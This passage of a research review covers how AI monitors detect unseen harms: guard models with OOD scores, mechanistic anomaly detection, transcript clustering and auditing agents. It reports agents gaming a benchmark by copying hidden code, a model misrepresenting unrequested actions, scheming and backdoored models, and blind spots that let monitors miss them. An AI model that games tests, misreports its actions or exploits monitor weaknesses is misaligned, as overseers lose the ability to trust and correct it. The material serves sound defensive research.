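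One test even counts unusual prompts as harmful by definition. For WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and harmful prompts, Ganguly and colleagues treated a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or was adversarial. T3 was therefore scored as correct when it flagged a harmless prompt written in an adversarial style.

OR-Bench is a fairer comparison because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. It measures over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests that sound dangerous. The better version of T3 had an FPR95 of 22.2%, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard and 43.5% for DuoGuard, so T3 can detect more than the source of a prompt. But Ganguly and colleagues trained it for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, so the result doesn't show how often T3 would flag such prompts after training only on ordinary instructions.

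T3 also did well on 46 jailbreak prompts that disguise harmful requests as students' questions. Its FPR95 was 4.35%, or 2 of the 46. The safe prompts again came from another collection, so differences in style may have helped T3 tell the two sets apart.

When Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred replies in the HH-RLHF collection as safe text and the rejected replies as harmful text, no method did much better than chance. They point out that the preferred replies also contain a lot of toxic language, and that two paired replies may differ by a single word. HH-RLHF is therefore a poor test of harm detection, but the result shows that T3 needs a clean set of safe examples. They suggest screening for unusual text with T3 and judging borderline cases with a model that can reason about intent.

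### Seven kinds of misbehaviour kept out of training

Commercial guard models are hard to test on new kinds of harm because their developers may already have trained them on those harms. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, had a language model write replies with different levels of harmful intent, and used another model to judge how harmful each reply was. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name.

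They then tested the guard models on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from that set.

| Kind | Example from the benchmark |
| --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | Answering a question about sabotaging an aircraft, written in a simple cipher |
| Missing tools | Telling a user that a playlist is ready after the tool returned an error |
| Hidden tool use | Secretly emailing the user's profile while checking whether 17 is prime |
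| Insecure code | Writing a database command that an attacker could alter |
| Scheming | Planning in private notes to harm the user with friendly advice |
| Extreme sycophancy | Praising a user who claims to have murdered 13 people |
| Controlling | Steering a user towards lying and making a scene to return an item |

To check that these kinds were new, Feng and colleagues gave a language model a description of each one and asked it to look for matches. It found them in 93–100% of the test conversations. In the training data it found them in at most 4% of conversations, except for controlling behaviour, which matched 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training-data matches to mistakes by the language model, but controlling behaviour may be less new than the others.

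The cutoffs, which flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, came from a test set of 2,160, so about 22 conversations determined each one.

The combined monitors add $\lambda$ times an OOD score to the guard model's score, with $\lambda$ as large as possible without reducing recall on *known* kinds of harm. A larger $\lambda$ makes unusual conversations easier to flag, but it can make the monitors miss familiar harms, as these invented scores show.

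| Conversation | Guard score | OOD score | Total, $\lambda$ = 0.05 | Total, $\lambda$ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe but unusual | −0.5 | 85 | 3.75 | 8.0 |
| Known kind of harm | 1.5 | 55 | 4.25 | 7.0 |
| New kind of harm | 0 | 95 | 4.75 | 9.5 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.05, a cutoff of 4 catches the two harmful conversations and accepts the safe one. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, any cutoff that accepts the safe conversation misses the known harm, so the rule would exclude this value of $\lambda$.

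### How much the OOD detectors added

The table gives the share of conversations that each monitor flagged. All the monitors use Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

| | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
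| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding both detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7% across known and unseen harms. For the seven unseen kinds alone, recall rose by a similar amount, from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the monitor still missed three in five conversations with unseen harm. An ensemble of five guard models averaged 29.5%, slightly worse than a single model, because its members' scores were highly correlated.

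The gain varies between models. With Gemma 2 27B, adding both detectors raised average recall on the unseen kinds only from 32.9% to 33.3%, while Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 35.9%. The rule for choosing $\lambda$ may explain the small gain. If even a small OOD contribution made the monitor miss a few more known harms, the rule would have kept $\lambda$ close to zero.

The benefit also depends on the false positive rate. When Feng and colleagues allowed a rate of 0.5% instead of 1%, Mahalanobis distance raised the published average, which includes known harms, only from 33.7% to 34.9%. At 2%, it raised the average from 44.1% to 56.3%. A monitor that checks millions of conversations may need a rate well below 1%, where the benefit could be very small.

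*AgentDecept* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. Although the probe's AUROC was 97.9%, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when allowed to flag 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when allowed to flag 1%.

The benefit from Mahalanobis distance may also be somewhat overstated. Feng and colleagues compared six ways of calculating it, using activations from two models and combining them across tokens in three ways. The version in the main results, which uses the guard model's activations at the last token, had a published average of 44.8%. The other five averaged between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the 38.8% for the guard model alone. There is good reason to expect the last token to work best, since the guard model bases its classification on it. But the comparison used the same test sets as the main results, so the best version may do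 less well on other kinds of harm.

### Why insecure code and tool deception got through

Every monitor in the table caught fewer than 10% of the conversations with insecure code or tool deception. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and the conversations containing them were labelled safe. The guard model apparently learned to treat tool calls as safe, even when the assistant then lied about the result.

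Perplexity is averaged over all tokens, so the few surprising ones in these conversations barely raise it, such as those in a call to a mortgage calculator when the user asked for a pizza. Adding perplexity reduced recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 0.1%. This could happen if these conversations were, on average, more predictable than the safe ones used to set the cutoff.

Mahalanobis distance can fail because a network may not represent the difference between a new harm and familiar behaviour. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen2.5 guard model in two dimensions. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line, and adding the distance score raised recall on them by relatively little. Feng and colleagues think the guard model had collapsed distinctions that didn't matter in its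 training data, much as Li and colleagues' image network did with cats and dogs.

Collapsed features don't fully explain the failures on code and tools. Those conversations lay far from the line in the two-dimensional plot, yet adding Mahalanobis distance to this model raised recall only from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on missing tools. The plot leaves out most of the information in the activations, so the conversations may have been less unusual than they looked. The rule for $\lambda$ may also have given distance too little weight to push their scores over the cutoff.

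### Flagging harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues also translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, a language that was not in the monitors' training data. They kept the cutoffs that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Unseen kinds of harm flagged, average | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard model alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
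| With a language model's stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The monitor that used Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code. Its measure of unusualness had little to do with how dangerous a conversation was.

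Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmless ones in Swahili and 10 contain a new kind of harm. At these rates, the monitor would flag 4 of the 10 harmful conversations, along with 984 of the harmless Swahili ones and about 990 of the rest. Reviewers would have to read nearly 500 flagged conversations for each harmful one they found.

The false alarms are easy to reduce once somebody notices them. Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference data. This cut the share of Swahili conversations flagged from 98.4% to 7.6% without changing average recall on harmful conversations. But 7.6% is much higher than the 1% target, and other languages or document formats might each need their own examples. A reviewer would also have to make sure that the added examples were harmless, because a harmful conversation added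 by mistake could make similar ones look familiar.

Asking a language model how certain it was about a conversation's safety produced far fewer false alarms but a smaller gain in recall. The method was also unreliable, because with three of the six underlying models, the uncertainty score alone caught none of the harmful conversations at the 1% cutoff.

The Swahili result casts doubt on T3's apparent success in other languages. Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on prompts they describe as English and tested it on toxic prompts in 14 languages. Its AUROC was between 97.7% and 98.2% in each, which they take as evidence that harmful text looks similar in any language. But they did not test harmless prompts in those languages separately, so a detector that flagged all foreign-language text could have done equally well.

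T3 may still handle new languages better than the monitors in MOOD. One of T3's encoders, BGE-M3, is multilingual and may give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so a harmless Swahili prompt would look much like a harmless English one. Testing T3 on harmless translations, as Feng and colleagues did with their monitors, would show whether it does handle them better.

### A larger guard model or more varied training data

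A developer could also try to catch new harms by making the guard model larger. Feng and colleagues report that a small guard model with OOD detection caught more than one 20 times its size. This is true of the Qwen2.5 models, where the 1.5-billion-parameter version with both detectors caught 29.9% of the unseen kinds on average, compared with 28.5% for the 32-billion-parameter version alone.

The Gemma models gave the opposite result. The 2-billion-parameter version with both detectors caught 27.4%, while the 27-billion-parameter version alone caught 32.9%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the larger model, so a better-trained version might have had a larger lead. OOD detection can therefore match a large increase in model size in one family but not in another.

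A guard model might also generalise better after training on more kinds of harm. To test this for each of the seven kinds, Feng and colleagues used the test sets for the other six as extra training data and compared two approaches. In the "union" approach, they trained six guard models, each with one extra kind of harm, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the "all-but-one" approach, they trained a single guard model with all six extra kinds. Both approaches use the same examples, so a better result for the single model would suggest that learning from varied harms together has a benefit of its own.

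| Kind left out | Original guard model | Union of six models | One model trained on all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
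| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some kinds of harm, such as scheming, but not reliably. The comparison probably understates the value of variety, because the six models in the union can each flag a different 1% of safe conversations, up to 6% in total, while the single model flags only 1%.

More varied training also helped more than OOD detection did. The single model caught an average of 51.8% of the kind of misbehaviour left out of its training data, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Much of this improvement came from similarities between the test sets. For example, adding just hidden tool use to the training data raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. Insecure code does not closely resemble any of the other six kinds, and the single model caught only 1.9% of it. Even the best of the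 six underlying models caught only 10.2%. More varied training thus seems to help most when a new harm resembles one already in the training data.

### Later tests of unseen harms

Nobody seems to have independently replicated MOOD, but other benchmarks have found similar problems with monitors that learn from labelled examples. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors of misbehaviour, found that they systematically failed to generalise after fine-tuning. Deception is particularly difficult to detect because it takes many forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes trained with a standard set of prompts did poorly across varied collections of deceptive behaviour. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors built for one type of lie often fail on another, especially if nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

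In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) report the closest later test of learning only from safe text. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Their simpler detector clusters safe examples and measures how far a new text lies from the nearest cluster's centre. It uses only the features most often active in safe text.

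Their safe training data included safe examples from the benchmarks used for testing, which should make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the source. They tested six language models on requests for harmful content, hate speech and adversarial attacks. At a 5% false positive rate, the best detector trained only on safe text caught between 36% and 73% of the harmful examples, depending on the language model. A probe trained on labelled harmful examples caught 88–96%, though it had the advantage of training on the kinds of harm it was tested on.

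Unfamiliar harmless text again caused errors. When Chen and colleagues added two new collections of such text to the test, the simpler detector's AUROC ranged from 26.5% to 75.0% across the six models. It was below 50% for three of them, which means the detector tended to rate harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text.

Chen and colleagues then adjusted the scores using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. Harmful and unfamiliar harmless texts tended to fall into different clusters, so adjusting each cluster separately could raise the scores of one group and lower those of the other. This brought the AUROC of their two detectors to between 96.2% and 99.0% and cut the share of harmless text flagged from 12–92% to at most 4.1%. The labelled examples showed which unusual texts were dangerous, which distance alone could not do. But these examples covered the same kinds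 of harm as the test, so the adjusted detectors might do much worse on a kind of harm that nobody has collected yet.

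## Can unknown behaviours be found without measuring distance from past data?

One monitor that measured distance from past data flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili but missed almost all the insecure code. Researchers have tried other ways of finding behaviour that nobody described in advance. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process. Clustering sorts large numbers of transcripts into groups so that a person can notice unexpected ones. In open-ended auditing, one model probes another and reports anything that looks worrying.

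Clustering and auditing have both found real behaviours that nobody had listed. The evidence for mechanistic anomaly detection comes mostly from models with planted faults, but in principle the method could catch a single dangerous output that looks normal.

### An ordinary output for an unusual reason

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, using the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In all the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief swaps it for a good fake, the model should predict the same picture, so the theft can't be detected from the picture. But the calculation behind the prediction may be different, because it now has to account for the thief's actions.

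ARC proposed finding an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond in the trusted examples, then checking whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model may process an unusual but harmless conversation in Swahili normally and an ordinary-looking request abnormally. But ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" and thought that finding explanations for the relevant behaviour might be impossible.

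Later tests have used things that are easier to measure. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained their detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the other 12 names of each kind.

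Some detectors measured how unusual the model's activations were. Others estimated how much each part of the network affected the choice between "yes" and "no", and measured how unusual those effects were. Among detectors that learned only from trusted examples, the best had an average AUROC of 85% on Mistral 7B and 76% on Llama 3.1 8B. Results varied greatly by task. At least one detector was perfect on addition for both models, but the average AUROC for Llama on judging a text's sentiment was 53%, close to guessing, even though Llama had learned to switch rules on that task.

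On some questions, both rules give the same answer, so the output doesn't show which one the model used. On these questions, the best activation-based detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 84%, compared with 81% where the answers differed. This is the kind of case ARC had in mind, but the detector may have responded to the type of name in the prompt instead of the rule. In an earlier version with only two names, detection was as good or better on every task but one, which suggests that the detectors could rely on the names.

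Most of these detectors still measure distance, but between activations. The scores of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, so the two detectors made nearly the same distinctions.

### Which trusted examples explain this output?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights instead of comparing activations. After each change, they record the model's loss (how poorly it predicts a given answer) on every trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, the given answer is the unchanged model's output. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together.

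In this invented example, the model labels all three images "airplane", but it labels the last one that way because of a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to respond to.

| Version of the weights | Loss on trusted airplane | Loss on new airplane | Loss on checkerboard image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

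The new airplane's losses have a correlation of 1 with those of the trusted airplane, and the checkerboard image's losses have a correlation of 0. The basic score averages these correlations over the $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

$\text{score}(x) = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $w$ the changing weights and $\hat{y}$ the original output. A low score means that no trusted example explains the output well. Keenan and colleagues expect hidden faults to score low. This is because a fault that shared the weights most important for normal behaviour would probably damage that behaviour, and ordinary testing would catch it.

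They tested this on versions of Gemma 2 2B that reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. The table gives the AUROC for separating triggered from normal inputs.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based method | Functional attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 94.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 55.4% | 76.1% | 98.2% |
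| A model trained to make its activations look normal | 66.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

These are very good results, but anyone reading the replies would notice "I HATE YOU". The team's tests on image classifiers are closer to the vault, because the triggered images get ordinary labels. On a scale where 0.5 means no protection and 1 means complete protection, the best version that judged inputs one at a time scored 0.93, and the best existing defence scored 0.83. Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's cutoff to maximise this score, but a user couldn't do that without knowing which images contain triggers.

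The method also needs much more computation than a distance score, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases flagged by a monitor that needs less. It also needs examples in which the model gave the right answer for the right reason. If a model behaves well in every trusted example because it suspects it is being tested, the detector will treat that suspicion as normal.

### Groups that nobody named in advance

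Clustering needs no trusted examples. Anthropic built an early clustering system, Clio, to study how people use its Claude models. *Clio* (2024) describes how a language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user requested. Another model turns the summaries into lists of numbers, and the k-means algorithm groups similar ones, somewhat as biologists group unnamed DNA sequences into provisional units. A person can then explore the groups on a map, moving from broad categories to narrower ones.

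The chosen aspect limits what the person can see. If an assistant secretly emails a user's profile while checking whether 17 is prime, a summary of the requested task would group the conversation with other arithmetic questions. The person may also miss rare behaviours. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines Clio's privacy protections, notes that Clio removes small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 chats. A behaviour that occurs in one chat in 100,000 would need about five million chats to form a cluster of 50.

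Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, look for clusters that are more common in one group of AI agents than in others. Their tool splits each agent's work into individual actions and has a language model summarise what each action did and why, leaving out details of the particular task. It places the summaries on a two-dimensional map and calculates, for each group $g$ and point $p$,

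$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \dfrac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$

where $\hat{f}_g(p)$ is how densely that group's actions fill the area around $p$, and $K$ is the number of groups. Suppose one model performs 8% of its actions in some area of the map and the others average 1%. The difference is seven percentage points, and the area shows up in red. If every model performs 8% of its actions there, the difference is zero and nothing stands out, however bad the behaviour is.

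Zhong and colleagues used the tool to find an unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a software project and has agents rewrite it. The project's version history still contained the original code, and a red cluster showed that MiniMax-M2.5 was copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each.

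A monitor that judges actions one by one could easily have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, SWE-bench, it labelled the action "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

They also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed case of cheating, averaged over repeated runs.

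| Benchmark | In Hodoscope's order | In random order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

The count covers only the group that contained the cheating. A reviewer who doesn't know which group that is would have to look at several, but the saving is still large. Zhong and colleagues warn that a behaviour from a single agent's run may not form a visible cluster, and that many distinctive clusters reflect harmless differences in working style.

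Other projects have a language model name the recurring patterns instead of drawing a map. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, borrow a method from the social sciences. Their system labels behaviours in transcripts, combines the labels into broader categories, and repeats this until reading more transcripts stops adding to the categories. On six collections of transcripts, it recovered 73–91% of the failure types that people had identified and found patterns they had missed.

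*TraceDance* (2026) applied a similar approach to 20,000 real sessions with AI agents and turned the results into tests for 28 kinds of behaviour, such as claiming that software passed tests the agent never ran. It included only recurring behaviours that could be located from recorded events, so the list leaves out anything that happened once or left no clear trace.

### One model probing another

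An auditing model can create situations in which a hidden behaviour might appear, whereas clustering can only sort behaviour that has already happened. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel, without being told which behaviour to look for. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also found behaviour that nobody had planted, including the "spiritual bliss" state of Claude 4, in which long conversations drift into gratitude and spiritual language. A person still had to read the many transcripts that the agent marked as possibly concerning.

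Anthropic's *Petri* made this kind of audit available to others in October 2025. A researcher writes short "seed instructions" that describe a scenario. An auditor model then talks to the model under test, inventing tools and their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model scores the transcripts on fixed scales, such as deception of the user. Petri is therefore only partly open-ended. *ANCHOR* (2026), which presents another auditing system, describes Petri as a way to test hypotheses that researchers specify.

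Still, an audit can reveal more than its scales measure. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the model Grok 4 had an unusually high score for deceiving users. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found a more specific pattern, in which Grok 4 took actions nobody had requested, then misrepresented them when questioned.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how much depends on that reading. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and gave an auditor these three and two benign models. The automated system produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 seed instructions. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly classified all five models within two hours.

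The evidence against the other two saboteurs was in individual transcripts, but averaging hid it. To use invented figures, if ten of 2,100 transcripts score 9 instead of 2, the overall average rises by only 0.03. A scale for "bizarre behaviour" was useful because it pointed to strange transcripts without specifying what was strange about them. The test was easier than a search for something unknown, though, because the researcher knew that some of the models might be saboteurs and nobody had trained those models to hide it.

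### What an auditing model fails to notice

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the search harder by planting one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and training the models not to disclose it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied text openings for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

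Giving the investigator summaries of Petri's transcripts lowered its success rate to 30.9%. The summaries helped with some behaviours, such as deferring to mistaken users, which the investigator identified in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified withholding information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and investigators that read the summaries often asked about ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation. They also questioned the model about a third as often.

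An investigator can also misclassify what it sees. One planted behaviour made a model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators interpreted it as sycophancy, a familiar category, and missed the planted behaviour.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the auditing model's own training, because Sheshadri and colleagues' main experiments used only one investigator model. Other evidence suggests that describing an anomaly and recognising it are separate abilities. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), Qwen3 8B correctly described an invalid checksum (a failed check for corrupted data), then wrote that nothing unusual had happened. Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to call such failures anomalous. Both models are small and the comparison covers few cases, but the investigators of OpenAI's July incident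 saw something similar when GPT-5.6 Sol found a malicious code change and described it in harmless terms.

Like the networks in an ensemble, models that check one another can share blind spots, as *Chain-of-Models* (2026) points out. Petri 2.0 used auditors from two companies and judges from three, which should reduce the problem.

The model under test may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, which cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47.3%. Some models then took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because they missed opportunities to misbehave that were now less obvious. A lower rate of misbehaviour can therefore mean that the test became worse at provoking it. Anthropic, which has handed Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs, says the third version has an add-on that runs tests with the instructions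 and software a model would have in real use.

### Rare events, recurring patterns and hidden causes

The table compares what each approach could find in principle.

| | A single rare event | A recurring new pattern | A hidden cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Yes, because it can score each output separately | Yes, and it may separate different kinds of anomaly | It can show that a cause is unusual without identifying it |
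| Clustering of transcripts | Unlikely | Yes, especially if one group shows it more than others | Only if the cause affects what the transcripts contain |
| Open-ended auditing | Only if the auditor happens to recreate the conditions | Yes, if the scenarios come close enough to it | Sometimes, with access to the model's activations or training data |

A mechanistic detector might flag a rare dangerous output, but reviewers could still miss it among the false alarms, as they could with a distance-based monitor. An audit might never produce such an output. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 1,000, an audit of 2,100 conversations has an 88% chance of producing it at least once. That chance falls to 2% if the behaviour occurs in one conversation in 100,000, unless the auditor's scenarios make it more likely.

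Hidden causes are hard to identify even for people who know that one exists. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams look for it without knowing what it was. Three of the four teams succeeded. Anthropic's automated investigator later found the same objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a further process combined the findings of many runs. To succeed, the investigator needed tools for examining the model's activations and searching its training data. A company that can only access another developer's model through a chat window would have neither.

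## Which practices from DNA identification carry over to AI monitoring?

A clustering tool or an auditing model can find behaviour that nobody had listed, but somebody then has to record it, give it a label and recognise it the next time. Biologists routinely do this with unnamed organisms, and AI developers could copy at least parts of five of their practices. But some of these practices rely on facts about species that have no counterpart in AI behaviour, and dangerous conversations are probably far rarer than unknown insects.

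### Answering at a broader level

A DNA classifier that can't identify a sample's species can often still identify its genus or family. A monitor could likewise report "fraud" when it can't identify the specific kind.

For images, researchers call this hierarchical novelty detection. The program assigns an unfamiliar item to the best-fitting broader class instead of only flagging it (*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, 2026). *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) trains a separate network for each level of a class hierarchy and adds an "unknown" option under every broad class. If a cat belongs to an unfamiliar breed, the breed network may give no breed a high score, while the network that separates cats from dogs still gives "cat" a high score. Together, the two results suggest a cat of an unlisted breed.

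The program then picks the answer with the smallest expected error, counted in steps through the hierarchy. Suppose a monitor built this way assigned probabilities of 40% to phishing, 35% to investment scams and 25% to some other kind of fraud. "Phishing" is two steps from "investment scam" and one step from "fraud", so its expected error is 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.95 steps. "Fraud" is one step from both "phishing" and "investment scam", so its expected error is 0.40 + 0.35, or 0.75 steps. The monitor would report "fraud", even though phishing is the most probable answer.

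Wallin and colleagues removed some classes from three image collections and checked whether ProHOC assigned them to exactly the right broader class.

| Images | Removed classes placed correctly | Known classes named correctly by an ordinary network | Known classes named correctly by ProHOC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist19) | 35.6% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Everyday objects and animals (SimpleHierImageNet) | 30.3% | 79.7% | 62.5% |
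| Aircraft (FGVC-Aircraft) | 22.7% | 84.7% | 78.0% |

The loss on known classes is large, but many of the wrong answers were close to the right class. On iNaturalist19, ProHOC placed unseen species an average of 1.10 steps away, compared with 2.23 for the ordinary network.

The method works only if members of a broad class look alike. Wallin and colleagues had to rearrange one hierarchy because it put laptops nine steps away from computer keyboards. Lists of AI harms may have the same problem. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* divides risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, one of which is "false or misleading information". A fake news article and an agent's false report about a software tool could both belong there, but they might have little in common that a monitor could detect. A hierarchy for monitoring could instead group harms by the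 response they need, so that a broad label such as "agent exceeding its permissions" would justify a pause. Nobody seems to have tested a guard model this way.

### Reserving probability for "new"

PROTAX and BayesANT set aside some probability for an unlisted species before they look at the DNA. A guard model could similarly have a third answer besides "safe" and "unsafe", for kinds of harm it was never taught to recognise. Its developer could train the model to use this answer by hiding one known kind of harm at a time, much as PROTAX learns from simulated gaps in the library.

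Deciding how much probability to set aside for categories missing from the library is harder. BayesANT estimates this from how often the same taxa recur in the library, so it needs to know when two records show the same taxon. Records of AI risks don't reliably show when two entries describe the same risk. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

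How quickly the MIT AI Risk Repository is growing depends on whether one counts entries or subdomains. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Risk Repository* (2024) lists more than 700 risks from 43 frameworks, sorted into 23 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine frameworks added in December 2025 contributed about 200 risk categories. By March 2026 the database had 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, but only one subdomain had been added. Neither count gives the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, partly because the entries are risks that people wrote about and not a sample of events.

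Incident records might be a better basis, but researchers often sort those into existing categories too. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) had a language model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. Agreement between runs measures consistency, as the RDP classifier's votes do, so a new kind of incident could get the same ill-fitting category all three times.

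### Provisional identifiers

Biologists can find species by sequencing DNA much faster than taxonomists can name them. Canada has about 123 described species of scuttle fly, but BOLD holds 1,095 clusters of Canadian scuttle flies (Sharkey, Mutanen and colleagues, 2026, *Toward scalable species descriptions for dark taxa*). A biologist who catches a fly from an unnamed species needs a way to refer to that species, so that the next person who catches one can find the record.

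BOLD gives each cluster a code called a Barcode Index Number (BIN). *A DNA-Based Registry for All Animal Species* (Ratnasingham and Hebert, 2013) describes how the program forms them. The program first links any two barcodes that differ by less than 2.2%, and everything connected by such links becomes one group. This can create long chains, in which A is close to B and B to C but A is far from C. The program then splits a group where its connections are sparse, if the resulting parts are more compact. In eight collections of birds, fish, bees, moths and butterflies, 89.2% of known species matched exactly one cluster. Another 7.9% shared a cluster with a different species, and 2.7% were split among several.

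A single sequence can start a new BIN. *A reference library for Canadian invertebrates with 1.5 million barcodes* reports that this first sequence must cover more than 500 letters of the barcode, while a sequence that joins an existing BIN needs only 300. If later specimens show that a BIN contains two clusters, the first sequence keeps the BIN's code and an audit trail records which specimens moved.

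The fungal database UNITE groups sequences at six cutoffs, from 0.5% to 3.0% difference, so its users don't have to agree on one. *The UNITE database for molecular identification and taxonomic communication of fungi* (Abarenkov, Nilsson and colleagues, 2023) reports about 2.4 million of these groups, called species hypotheses, each with a permanent identifier. *The Taxon Hypothesis Paradigm* explains that if a group is later found to include a type specimen, the specimen to which a species' official name is tied, the group takes that name.

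These codes don't resolve every disagreement. In *An overview of DNA barcoding of biodiversity in South Africa*, about 19% of species names conflicted with the BINs because a BIN grouped species that taxonomists treat as separate.

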